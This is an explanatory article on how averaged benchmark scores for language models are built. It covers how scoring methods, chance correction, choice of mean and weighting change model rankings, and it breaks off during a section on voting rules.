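# Averaged benchmark scores as a measure of general capability in language models, and why knowledge and reasoning scores diverge

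## What goes into an averaged benchmark score?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. To compare models, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark tests only a narrow range of abilities, so developers and testers commonly run several and publish the mean of the results, called the average score. Each score that goes into the average is called a subscore and comes from one benchmark or one group of benchmarks.

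### How a language model produces an answer

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to build whole sentences.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. Models differ enormously in how many they have. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models of roughly 9 to 30 million parameters, built for devices such as smartwatches, that begin replies for a 235-billion-parameter model to finish. "Small model" has no official definition, but about 20 billion parameters is a reasonable upper limit.

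Training sets the parameters, usually in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust them to make the model better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on example conversations or rewarding the model for correct answers. Cheng and colleagues pretrained on about 1.5 billion tokens of chat text and fine-tuned on another 323 million. Large models are pretrained on trillions of tokens.

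Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because the model calculates each new token from all the text before it, so later steps can use the partial results it has already written.

### The five usual groups of tests

Commonsense tests concern everyday situations. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short scene, and in PIQA, the better of two ways to reach a physical goal. WinoGrande is a large set of sentences, each with a gap that the model must match to one of two people or things. It grew out of the older Winograd Schema Challenge. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) includes an example of the older kind, in which Mark told Pete lies about himself, Pete put them in his book, and "he" should have been more truthful. The reader has to work out that "he" is Mark.

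Knowledge tests mostly require recalling facts. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One question is about how glucose enters a muscle cell, and the correct option names a transporter protein, GLUT4. TriviaQA has quiz questions without answer options.

The science group ranges from school exams to doctoral-level questions. In a typical item from ARC, a set of school science questions, the model must choose whether dry palms, wet palms, or palms covered in oil or lotion will warm up fastest when rubbed together. The answer is dry palms, because of friction. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions in GPQA so that laypeople would fail them and experts would find them fairly easy. GPQA's makers ask others not to publish examples, according to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a post by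 Hugging Face, which hosts many of the openly available models.

In reading tests, the model answers questions about a passage it is given. In one BoolQ item, the passage explains who owns and bottles Barq's root beer, and the question is whether it is a Pepsi product (no). The answers to SQuAD questions appear in a paragraph from Wikipedia. DROP is harder because the model often has to count things or subtract numbers mentioned in the passage.

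Reasoning tests require the model to derive its answer. In one GSM8K problem, a girl sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. It has to work out the May figure, 24, before it can add the two months to get 72. This is multi-step reasoning in its simplest form, where a later step depends on the result of an earlier one. MATH contains high-school competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks, including multi-step arithmetic and logical expressions but also sarcasm detection.

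The groups are loosely defined. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) classifies OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, as general knowledge, and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, as science. It is harder to determine whether "knowledge" and "reasoning" are separable abilities at all than to sort benchmarks into groups.

### Two ways of marking an answer

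Testers can mark a model without letting it write anything. They feed in the question, read off the probability the model gives to each fixed option, and count the answer as correct if the right option has the highest. Where the options are whole phrases, they add up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(option) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

Each token's probability is conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Each log-probability is zero or negative, so longer options tend to get lower totals simply because they are longer. Many testers therefore divide the total by the option's length, as Cheng and colleagues did.

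Alternatively, the model writes its answer, with or without a chain of thought, and a program extracts the final letter, number or phrase and compares it with the reference answer.

| Group | Test and format | Usual marking | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | HellaSwag, four options | Option probabilities | 25% |
| Commonsense | PIQA and WinoGrande, two options | Option probabilities | 50% |
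| Knowledge | MMLU, four options | Either | 25% |
| Knowledge | TriviaQA, open question | Written answer | Near 0 |
| Science | ARC, mostly four options | Option probabilities | About 25% |
| Science | GPQA, four options | Either | 25% |
| Reading | BoolQ, yes or no | Option probabilities | 50% |
| Reading | SQuAD and DROP, open question | Written answer | Near 0 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K and MATH, open question | Written answer, usually after a chain of thought | Near 0 |
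| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, mixed | Written answer, often after a chain of thought | Varies by task |

Chance level is the score to expect from random guessing.

The scoring method can affect a benchmark result as much as the choice of model. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares results from running the same MMLU questions through three testing programs. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% when it had to write the letter of its answer, 63.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters, and 48.8% when the program compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Falcon-40B, a smaller model, scored lower than LLaMA-65B under the first two methods but higher under the third, with 52.7%. The leaderboard showed four benchmarks at the time, so a 15-point drop on one would lower an equal-weight average by almost four points.

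Scoring written answers can also introduce errors. Hugging Face's version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, treated a colon as the end of the answer, which cut off wordy models mid-solution. Some of these models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero because of this rule, not poor reasoning, and later did decently on the much harder MATH benchmark.

Testers can't always choose how to score answers, because many commercial services no longer return token probabilities. For this reason, Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had models write the letter of their answer. Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so they had to add an instruction to give only a single letter. Their scores differed from the developers' published scores by as much as five points. Prompting also affects scores. Google reported 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini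 Ultra with an elaborate chain-of-thought method, against 83.7% with the ordinary method of placing five solved examples before each question.

### What equal weights do

With K benchmarks, the usual average is the sum of the K subscores divided by K, so each benchmark counts equally, however many questions it has. Pooling all the questions and taking the percentage correct instead can rank a different model first.

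In *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine English language tasks, a task's influence on the average depends heavily on whether questions or tasks are weighted equally. The smallest test set has 146 items and the largest about 391,000. If all the questions were pooled, the largest set would make up about 92% of them and the smallest about 0.03%. If the tasks are weighted equally, each contributes a ninth of the average. Assuming both sets are scored by plain accuracy, one item in the smallest then moves the average about 2,700 times as far as one in the largest.

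Two of the nine tests have 146 and 20,000 items. If model A scored 60% on the smaller test and 90% on the larger one, while model B scored 80% and 88%, B would have the higher equal-weight average, 84% to 75%. But A would have the higher score if the questions were pooled, 89.8% to 87.9%. Both calculations are valid, but pooling gives more weight to tests with more questions, while the equal-weight average depends on how people chose to divide the questions into benchmarks.

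What an average measures depends on which benchmarks go into it. Cheng and colleagues averaged HellaSwag, PIQA, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) and OpenBookQA. By the grouping above, this is 40% commonsense, 40% science, 20% reading and no multi-step mathematics. That mix is sensible for models that only have to begin a reply, but it is an odd measure of general capability. The name of a subscore can also mislead. Mai and Liang note that "MMLU" covers all 57 subjects on one Stanford leaderboard but only five on another, including abstract algebra and econometrics.

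### From GLUE to the indexes of 2026

GLUE made the single averaged score standard in language research. Its website showed scores for all nine tasks but ranked systems by their mean. Within little more than a year, the best system averaged 88.4, compared with an estimated 87.1 for people without special training, though it beat them on only four of the nine tasks. Its large leads on some tasks outweighed its deficits on others.

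GLUE was approaching saturation, the point at which leading models score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to distinguish them. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight harder tasks, again weighted equally. Wang and colleagues explained that they lacked "a fair criterion" for any other weighting. By early 2021, SuperGLUE was approaching saturation too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives an average of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa and 89.8 for humans, but warns that the higher average did not mean DeBERTa beat humans on every task.

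Meanwhile, developers chose which tests to run on their own models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), found that earlier work had tested the average model on 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, and that some prominent models had no scenario in common. The team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96%. They also measured more than accuracy, including toxicity and robustness to typing errors. HELM's overall ranking used the mean win rate, which *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) defines as the share of comparisons with other models, across scenarios, in which a model scores higher. Later versions went back to plain means. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), for example, the best model with openly available weights has a mean score of 0.786. HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026.

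Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in 2023, brought averaged scores to a much wider public. By June 2024 the company had replaced all its tests, because models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and questions from GSM8K had appeared in training data. The new set combined GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest part of MATH and a harder version of MMLU with tests of long-text reasoning and instruction following. The company also rescaled the scores so that random guessing would score zero. The leading model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged 43. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as archived, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

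The composites in use in late 2026 are rather different. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). About 60% of the total weight goes to tasks in which a model works through files, code or business software, and MMLU-style questions now make up only a small part. The firm revises the mixture often. It released version 4.1.1 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and by November the index was at version 5.0.1. The research group Epoch AI publishes another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The older method is still used for small models, as in the five-test mean of Cheng and colleagues from April 2026.

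### Why people want one number

An averaged score helps people choose among thousands of models without reading a score table for each one. Artificial Analysis offers its index to developers for this purpose and calls it a more useful summary than any other existing metric, though it concedes that the index may not suit every use. Hugging Face more cautiously advised its visitors that the overall ranking shows which model is better on average, and that someone with a particular job in mind should look at the relevant subscores.

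A single series also shows progress that would be hard to see in a few dozen separate charts. In Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led the field for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

People who train models also need a single number to guide their design choices. Cheng and colleagues compared five designs at about the same training cost, and a shallower model of 28.9 million parameters had a slightly higher mean score than a deeper one of 29.5 million. With separate subscores, they would have had to decide which tests mattered more. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act also relies on benchmarks in classifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, so the quality of benchmarks now has legal consequences.

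### The museum objection

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the construct validity of benchmarks of "general" ability, meaning the degree to which they measure the ability they are said to measure. It compares them to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street children's book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The character Grover visits and finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

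Part of Raji and colleagues' argument is that a suite measuring a general ability would draw its tasks from a theory of that ability, but the tasks they find are samples of convenience. The history of SuperGLUE supports this. Its makers put out a public call, received about 30 proposals, and dropped many because of licensing, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. Those are reasonable grounds, but none of them comes from a theory of language understanding.

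Raji and colleagues argue that knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained and carries over from one text to the next, whereas knowledge of the world is open-ended. A test that mixes the two, they say, cannot cover world knowledge, however many tasks it includes. On averages, they quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom wants 99%. A point gained on one dataset therefore need not mean the same as a point gained on another. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they want people to use them for concrete, well-defined tasks and stop calling the results general.

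The criticism about selection is sound, but it applies to particular suites. Liang and colleagues partly addressed it by first drawing up a taxonomy of uses, then choosing scenarios from it and listing what was missing. The objection that benchmarks are finite seems weaker as it stands. A driving test is finite too, but an examiner can still infer something from it about how a candidate will drive on unfamiliar roads, provided that people who do well on the tested roads also tend to do well on others. Raji and colleagues were also writing about GLUE-style systems, which developers commonly trained separately on each task's own examples. Developers now test a single model on every task, which makes an inference to untested tasks at least more plausible.

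It is plausible, but not established, that an averaged score measures general capability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a composite score assumes that each benchmark measures roughly one thing, that the totals are comparable signs of a smaller number of underlying abilities, and that answers to different questions are uncorrelated once those abilities are accounted for. Where these assumptions fail, two models can reach the same average through quite different mixtures of general capability, familiarity with one benchmark's quirks, and near-duplicate questions that count the same success twice.

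## How does the arithmetic decide which model comes first?

Suppose two invented models, A and B, have taken HellaSwag, ARC, BoolQ, MMLU and GSM8K. The table below gives their scores in percent. The last two columns adjust for guessing.

| Test | Chance level | A | B | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 80 | 76 | 73.3 | 68.0 |
| ARC | 25 | 60 | 56 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
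| BoolQ | 50 | 80 | 74 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| MMLU | 25 | 60 | 54 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 30 | 52 | 30.0 | 52.0 |
| Mean | | 62.0 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 49.6 |

A leads on four of the five tests, by 4, 4, 6 and 6 points, a total of 20, so it would come first if only wins counted. B leads only on GSM8K, but by 22 points. The plain mean counts a point the same on every test, so B's net lead of 2 points, divided by five tests, puts it first by 0.4 points.

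On HELM Arabic, which also ranks models by the plain mean, Stanford CRFM reports that Arabic.AI LLM-X has the highest mean and the highest score on six individual tests. Unlike B's lead, a lead that broad would survive most changes to the arithmetic.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that guessed at random would score about 50% on BoolQ and about 0% on GSM8K, so a raw score of 50 means very different things on the two tests. The usual correction, with scores written as fractions, is:

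corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score will then be k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the formula. A model that knew 60% of the answers on BoolQ and guessed right on half of the other 40% would score 80%, as A did.

Subtracting the chance level takes the same amount off both models' scores, so only the division can change their order. It turns one raw point into 1.33 corrected points on a four-option test and 2 on BoolQ, but leaves it at 1 on GSM8K. A's 20 points of advantage grow to 30.7 while B's remain at 22, so A now comes first, 51.3 to 49.6. Leaving the raw scores alone and weighting BoolQ at 28.6%, GSM8K at 14.3% and the other three tests at 19% each would give the same ranking.

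Chance correction therefore reweights the tests, and Hugging Face described it that way when it introduced the correction on its second Open LLM Leaderboard. (The first leaderboard averaged raw scores, as a maintainer confirmed in Abulaphia's forum thread *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*) By raw average, the hardest of the six new tests were MATH (only its top difficulty level) and MMLU-Pro (a ten-option version of MMLU). After correction they were MATH and GPQA, because most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. The correction also makes gaps look bigger. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on corrected GPQA and its pretrained version scored 19.67, a gap of almost 15 points, compared with 11 in raw scores.

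Some benchmarks mix question formats, so a single chance level can't apply to the whole test. In another forum thread, *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer explains that each subtask gets its own chance level. In MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, the murder mysteries have two options, so their chance level is 50%.

The ranking can also depend on how the correction for chance treats scores below chance. In an example from Hugging Face, one model scores 0 on an open-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, and another scores 10 and 40. The first model leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. Hugging Face says that the second leads after correction, with about 5 to almost 0, but this is true only if a below-chance score counts as zero. Without that floor, the formula turns 40 into −20, and the first model leads with an average of 2 to −5. A floor at zero is sensible, since 40 on a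 two-option test is probably bad luck.

The correction is better than nothing when formats differ, but it assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses, will score 50% on average. The corrected score implies that it knows a third of the answers, when it has only partial knowledge of each one.

### Multiplying instead of adding

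The geometric mean multiplies the K scores and takes the Kth root. On the raw scores it is 61.6 for B and 58.6 for A, a much larger lead for B than on the plain mean. Because the scores are multiplied, the comparison depends on their ratios, not their differences. B's GSM8K score is 1.73 times A's, while A's leads on the other four benchmarks are ratios of 1.05, 1.07, 1.08 and 1.11, which multiply to only 1.35.

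However, chance correction also changes the ratios between scores. On the corrected scores, A's four leads multiply to 1.84, more than B's 1.73, so A has the higher geometric mean, 49.2 to 48.6. The ranking therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as the choice of mean.

Both means belong to a family called generalised means, or power means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s_Kᵖ) / K)^(1/p)

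The choice of p determines how far a model's high scores can make up for its low ones. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which on the raw scores is 60.8 for B and 54.5 for A. As p falls further, the result approaches the model's lowest score, 52 for B and 30 for A. When p is above 1, high scores count for more than in the ordinary mean, and with p = 2, A is ahead again, 64.7 to 63.3.

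### Equal weights, unequal influence

Each test has a weight of 20% in the plain mean, but its influence on the ranking depends on how much the models' scores on it differ. If every model scored exactly 80% on HellaSwag, the test would add 16 points to every average and have no effect on the order.

Suppose A and B belong to a larger field of models. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean, is 4 points on HellaSwag and BoolQ, 6 on ARC and MMLU, and 20 on GSM8K. Every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. The share of the variation in the average that comes from one test, sometimes called its effective weight, is:

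effective weight = nominal weight × covariance(test, average) / variance(average)

Covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. The effective weights always add up to 100%. Among these models, GSM8K has an effective weight of 57%, ARC and MMLU have 13% each, and HellaSwag and BoolQ have about 8% each. An "equally weighted" average of the five tests therefore ranks models mostly by grade-school mathematics. If models bunched together near the top of HellaSwag, with a standard deviation of one point, that test's effective weight would fall to about 2%. A test that ranked models in the opposite order to the others could have a negative effective weight.

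The usual remedy is to standardise the scores on each test by subtracting the mean score of all the models and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every test has the same spread. A's four leads are then 1, 0.67, 1.5 and 1 standard deviations, or 4.17 in total, and B's lead on GSM8K is 1.1, so A comes first.

I don't think this makes standardisation the right choice in general. Models may really differ more in mathematics than in commonsense, in which case the wide spread on GSM8K is information, and dividing by it discards some of that information. On a saturated test, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies differences that may be mostly noise. The result also depends on which other models are included. With only A and B, every test contributes a gap of the same size, so standardisation amounts to counting wins. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open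 LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so the spread partly reflects which models people chose to modify.

### Is the gap bigger than the noise?

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its makers might have written. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how much the score typically varies by chance. With 1,000 questions, A's 80% on BoolQ has a standard error of 1.3 points.

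If all five tests had 1,000 questions, the gap between the two plain means would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so B's lead of 0.4 is well within the noise. Chance correction stretches the errors along with the scores, so A's corrected lead of 1.7 has a standard error of 1.3 and isn't convincing either. Much of the argument about which formula to use therefore concerns gaps too small to rank the models. These standard errors treat the two models' errors as independent. In practice models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the standard error of the gap is somewhat smaller.

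Adding more questions would not remove every source of error. In data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that a model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than its architecture did. They warn against attributing this variance to the person alone, since it also includes differences in documentation and unrecorded differences in training.

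### Missing scores and duplicate tests

Suppose nobody has run B on GSM8K, the test where it scores lowest. B's average over its other four tests is 65.0, so its lead over A grows from 0.4 to 3.0 points. If we compare the models only on the four tests they share, A leads 70.0 to 65.0. If we count the missing score as zero, B's average is 52.0. Epoch AI avoids choosing how to handle missing scores by fitting its index to whichever benchmark scores each model has.

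A score of zero is reasonable if the model tried and failed, but not if the tester never ran the test. Artificial Analysis scores errors and missing attempts on its long-document test as zero, but doesn't publish results distorted by persistent faults in a company's service. Its scoring is more debatable on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, 272 of which come with an image. Models that can't take images receive only the text of those questions, and the firm still marks them out of 1,000. This makes sense for customers whose work includes pictures, but it is unfair to text-only models as a measure of how well they reason about text.

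Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If a sixth test is nearly a copy of MMLU, and A again scores 60 and B 54, the plain mean now favours A, 61.7 to 61.0, although nobody has learned anything new about either model. If the sixth test is instead nearly a copy of GSM8K, B's lead grows from 0.4 to 4 points. A high correlation between two tests doesn't prove that they are duplicates, because one broad ability could raise both scores. Duplication is a concern when the scores remain correlated after accounting for that ability. Hardy and colleagues found such leftover dependence among the leaderboard's questions under every statistical structure they assumed.

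### How Artificial Analysis sets its weights

The four categories of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index count equally, but the tests within them don't. These are the weights in version 5.0.1:

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produces files for long business projects |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Runs workflows across simulated business apps |
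| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes real open-source code |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Completes computing tasks by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Completes research tasks by typing commands |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solves physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recalls facts, or declines when unsure |
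| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answers hard knowledge and reasoning questions |

Fixed category weights limit the effect of duplicate tests, because another coding test would share the 25% for coding instead of taking weight from other categories. But the categories overlap. Terminal-Bench-Science counts as science, although models work on it through the same command-line program as on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These two tests and FrontierCode make up the 40% of the index that depends on working with code or a command line.

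Chance correction matters little here because almost all the answers are open-ended, but rescaling matters a good deal. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. To put the rating on the same scale as a percentage, the firm calculates (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. An advantage of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points on the test and, at the test's official weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, every gap would count double, even though the official weight would stay the same.

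Selecting questions can have the same effect. The hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Solving four more problems adds 5.7 points to a model's score on the full set of 70 but 10 points on the remaining 40, so the subset separates strong models more widely even though the test's weight is still 10%.

AA-Omniscience has two parts. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. Raising accuracy by 10 points therefore adds as much to the index as lowering the hallucination rate by 20 points. A model that declined every one of the 3,000 questions would score zero for accuracy but still get the full five points for not hallucinating. The weight given to honesty is a defensible choice by the people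 who designed the index.

Several of these tests are small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 and CritPt has 40. For a model that solves half the tasks, these three tests can together contribute a standard error of up to about 1.3 index points. Repeating each task reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are on the test. A one-point lead on the index is therefore weak evidence that a model is better at this sort of work in general.

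The weights also change. Artificial Analysis went through nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a Chinese copy of the ranking from the end of May, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61 and GPT-5.5 at 60 on version 4.0. In its June note on version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the same models 56 and 55. Both scores fell by five points, so the order and gap stayed the same, but a chart combining the two versions would show a false decline. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores in a gallery of models, checks the index version before each update.

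### What is one point worth?

There is a good case that points on an average have no fixed meaning as a unit, although people often treat them as one when they say that a model gained five points or that progress has slowed from ten points a year to four.

A percentage score on a single benchmark is the share of its tasks that a model completed. If the designers included many tasks of middling difficulty, scores will rise quickly as models pass through that range and then level off, even if the models' ability grows steadily. A sudden jump may come from broad improvement or from one new skill that lets a model solve dozens of similar problems, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. A model that scores 50% has completed half the tasks, which doesn't make it half as capable as a model that scores 100%.

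Averaging also has the problem that Raji and colleagues raised about comparing gains on different datasets. B's mean over the five tests rises by one point whether it gains five points on HellaSwag or five on GSM8K, but those gains may not be equal improvements in capability. Including more benchmarks helps only if their distortions are unrelated. They are probably related, because people build new benchmarks when the old ones stop separating the current models, so many of them will exaggerate differences around the same levels of ability.

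Stretching a single benchmark's scale doesn't change the order of the models, but stretching the scales of the tests in an average can. Chance correction only stretches each test's scale, and it swapped A and B. The common fallback claim that scores at least put models in order, even if the distances mean little, is therefore too generous for an average.

A difference in points can still be meaningful. If a company sends a model equal numbers of requests resembling each of the five tests, the plain mean is the share of requests it can expect the model to get right, and each extra point means one more correct answer per hundred requests. Differences are also easier to interpret on scales with natural units, such as the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks a model can finish, or the money an agent earns. Epoch AI designed its index to be linear, so that a ten-point gain should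 in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, whereas an average of whatever tests were available gives no reason to expect this.

### The AGI score

The most ambitious recent average is the AGI score, which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed in *A Definition of AGI* to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains of ability drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of data on cognitive tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, to favour breadth, and a total of 100 means AGI.

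| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This suite draws its tasks from a theory, unlike those that Raji and colleagues criticized, but it has the same problem with units. A model earns the two points for commonsense only by scoring above 85% on PIQA and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgement, with no partial credit. It earns one point for science by getting the top grade in an American advanced high-school exam in chemistry or biology, or in two such exams in physics. GPT-5's score of 57 adds up the points for the thresholds it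 passed, and nobody has shown that this puts it 57% of the way to any goal. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects.

GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that an arithmetic mean lets strengths elsewhere hide such a failure. He points out that human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable long-term memory. Engineered systems are also often limited by their weakest component. He therefore recalculates the score using generalised means for every exponent p from 1 down to −1 and averages the results.

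| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati starts GPT-5 at 58, a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero whatever the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, or floor. The choice of floor largely determines the result. With the domain scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, a floor of 1 point out of 100 gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 39. A floor of 0.0001 points gives 15, close to Fourati's figure, and a floor of 0.000001 gives 10. Fourati describes the floor as a minimal detectable competence, but no test in the set could detect a competence of 0.0001%.

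With that floor, a model that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has a geometric mean of 25, so it would rank below a model that scores 26 in every domain. In a simulation, Fourati raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30, which adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but increases the geometric mean from 15 to 54.

Fourati also cites outside evidence from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on it, closer to 24 than to 58. I give this little weight because percentages on unrelated scales can agree by accident, and easier puzzles would have produced a different match.

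### When should a strength make up for a weakness?

Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Fourati on what a perfect score is, since a model with 100 in every domain scores 100 under any of these means. They disagree about how to count partial progress, and the answer to that depends on what people want the model to do.

If the tasks are separate, strengths should offset weaknesses in the overall score. When someone sends a model five kinds of independent requests, its weakness at arithmetic doesn't affect its answers to the reading questions, and the user can send the arithmetic elsewhere. The arithmetic mean is right for this case, with each task weighted by its share of the requests.

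If one job needs all five abilities, and each score is the chance of getting one step right independently of the others, then the chance of completing the job is the product of the five scores rather than their average. A completes 6.9% of such jobs and B 8.8%, so B comes first. The geometric mean of the raw scores gives the same ranking. A weak score lowers the result more here than in an average because every job includes that step.

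Other weaknesses call for a minimum score. A job that needs at least 50% on GSM8K rules out A, whatever its reading scores, and one that needs at least 55% on MMLU rules out B. Artificial Analysis builds rules like this into individual tests. A workflow in AutomationBench-AA scores zero if the model breaks any guardrail, for example by changing a condition it was supposed to leave intact. GDP.pdf counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would pass about half its attempts, and one that met each 90% of the time would pass about a quarter. These rules apply only within each test. The index still adds up the test results in the ordinary way, so a model can make up for a poor score on GDP.pdf with a good one on FrontierCode.

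Fourati is right that a zero in a major domain should trouble anyone who calls a model's capability "general". But how heavily to penalise that zero is an empirical question, which we can't settle by analogy with people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, reading and writing with no long-term memory storage. The missing memory evidently didn't lower its scores on those tests, though it could make the model fail at a job that lasts for months. A steep penalty is justified only with evidence that the weak domain limits the work in question.

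Testers often have no particular use in mind, so it makes sense to try more than one rule and see whether the conclusion holds. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of an Italian model with 16 billion parameters once by score and once by rank. Either way, the model came out ahead of the four other Italian models and behind Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 nano.

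## Do win rates and voting rules rank models better than averages?

An average adds up points from different tests, although a point may not be worth the same on each. One way to avoid this problem is to keep only the order in which the models finish on each test. Combining those orders is much like counting votes in an election, with the benchmarks as voters and the models as candidates. Scholars have studied how to do this since the eighteenth century, in a field now called social choice theory, and many of their results apply directly to leaderboards.

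### Three ways to count the votes

Under pairwise majority, model X beats model Y if X scores higher on more of the benchmarks than Y does. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives each model points based on its rank on each benchmark. With n models, the best gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and the last gets none. The model with the most points over all the benchmarks ranks first. In 2022, HELM used the mean win rate, which is the share of a model's comparisons with other models that it wins.

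The last two rules produce the same ranking when there are no ties. A model in place r on a benchmark has n − r models below it, so it gets n − r Borda points and wins n − r of its n − 1 comparisons. Over K benchmarks:

mean win rate = Borda total / (K × (n − 1))

The divisor is the same for every model, so it can't change the order. If some models tie, the rules still give the same order as long as both count a tie the same way, for instance as half a win.

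Pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose three models, P, Q and R, finish in these orders on nine benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 3 | Q | R | P |
| 2 | R | P | Q |

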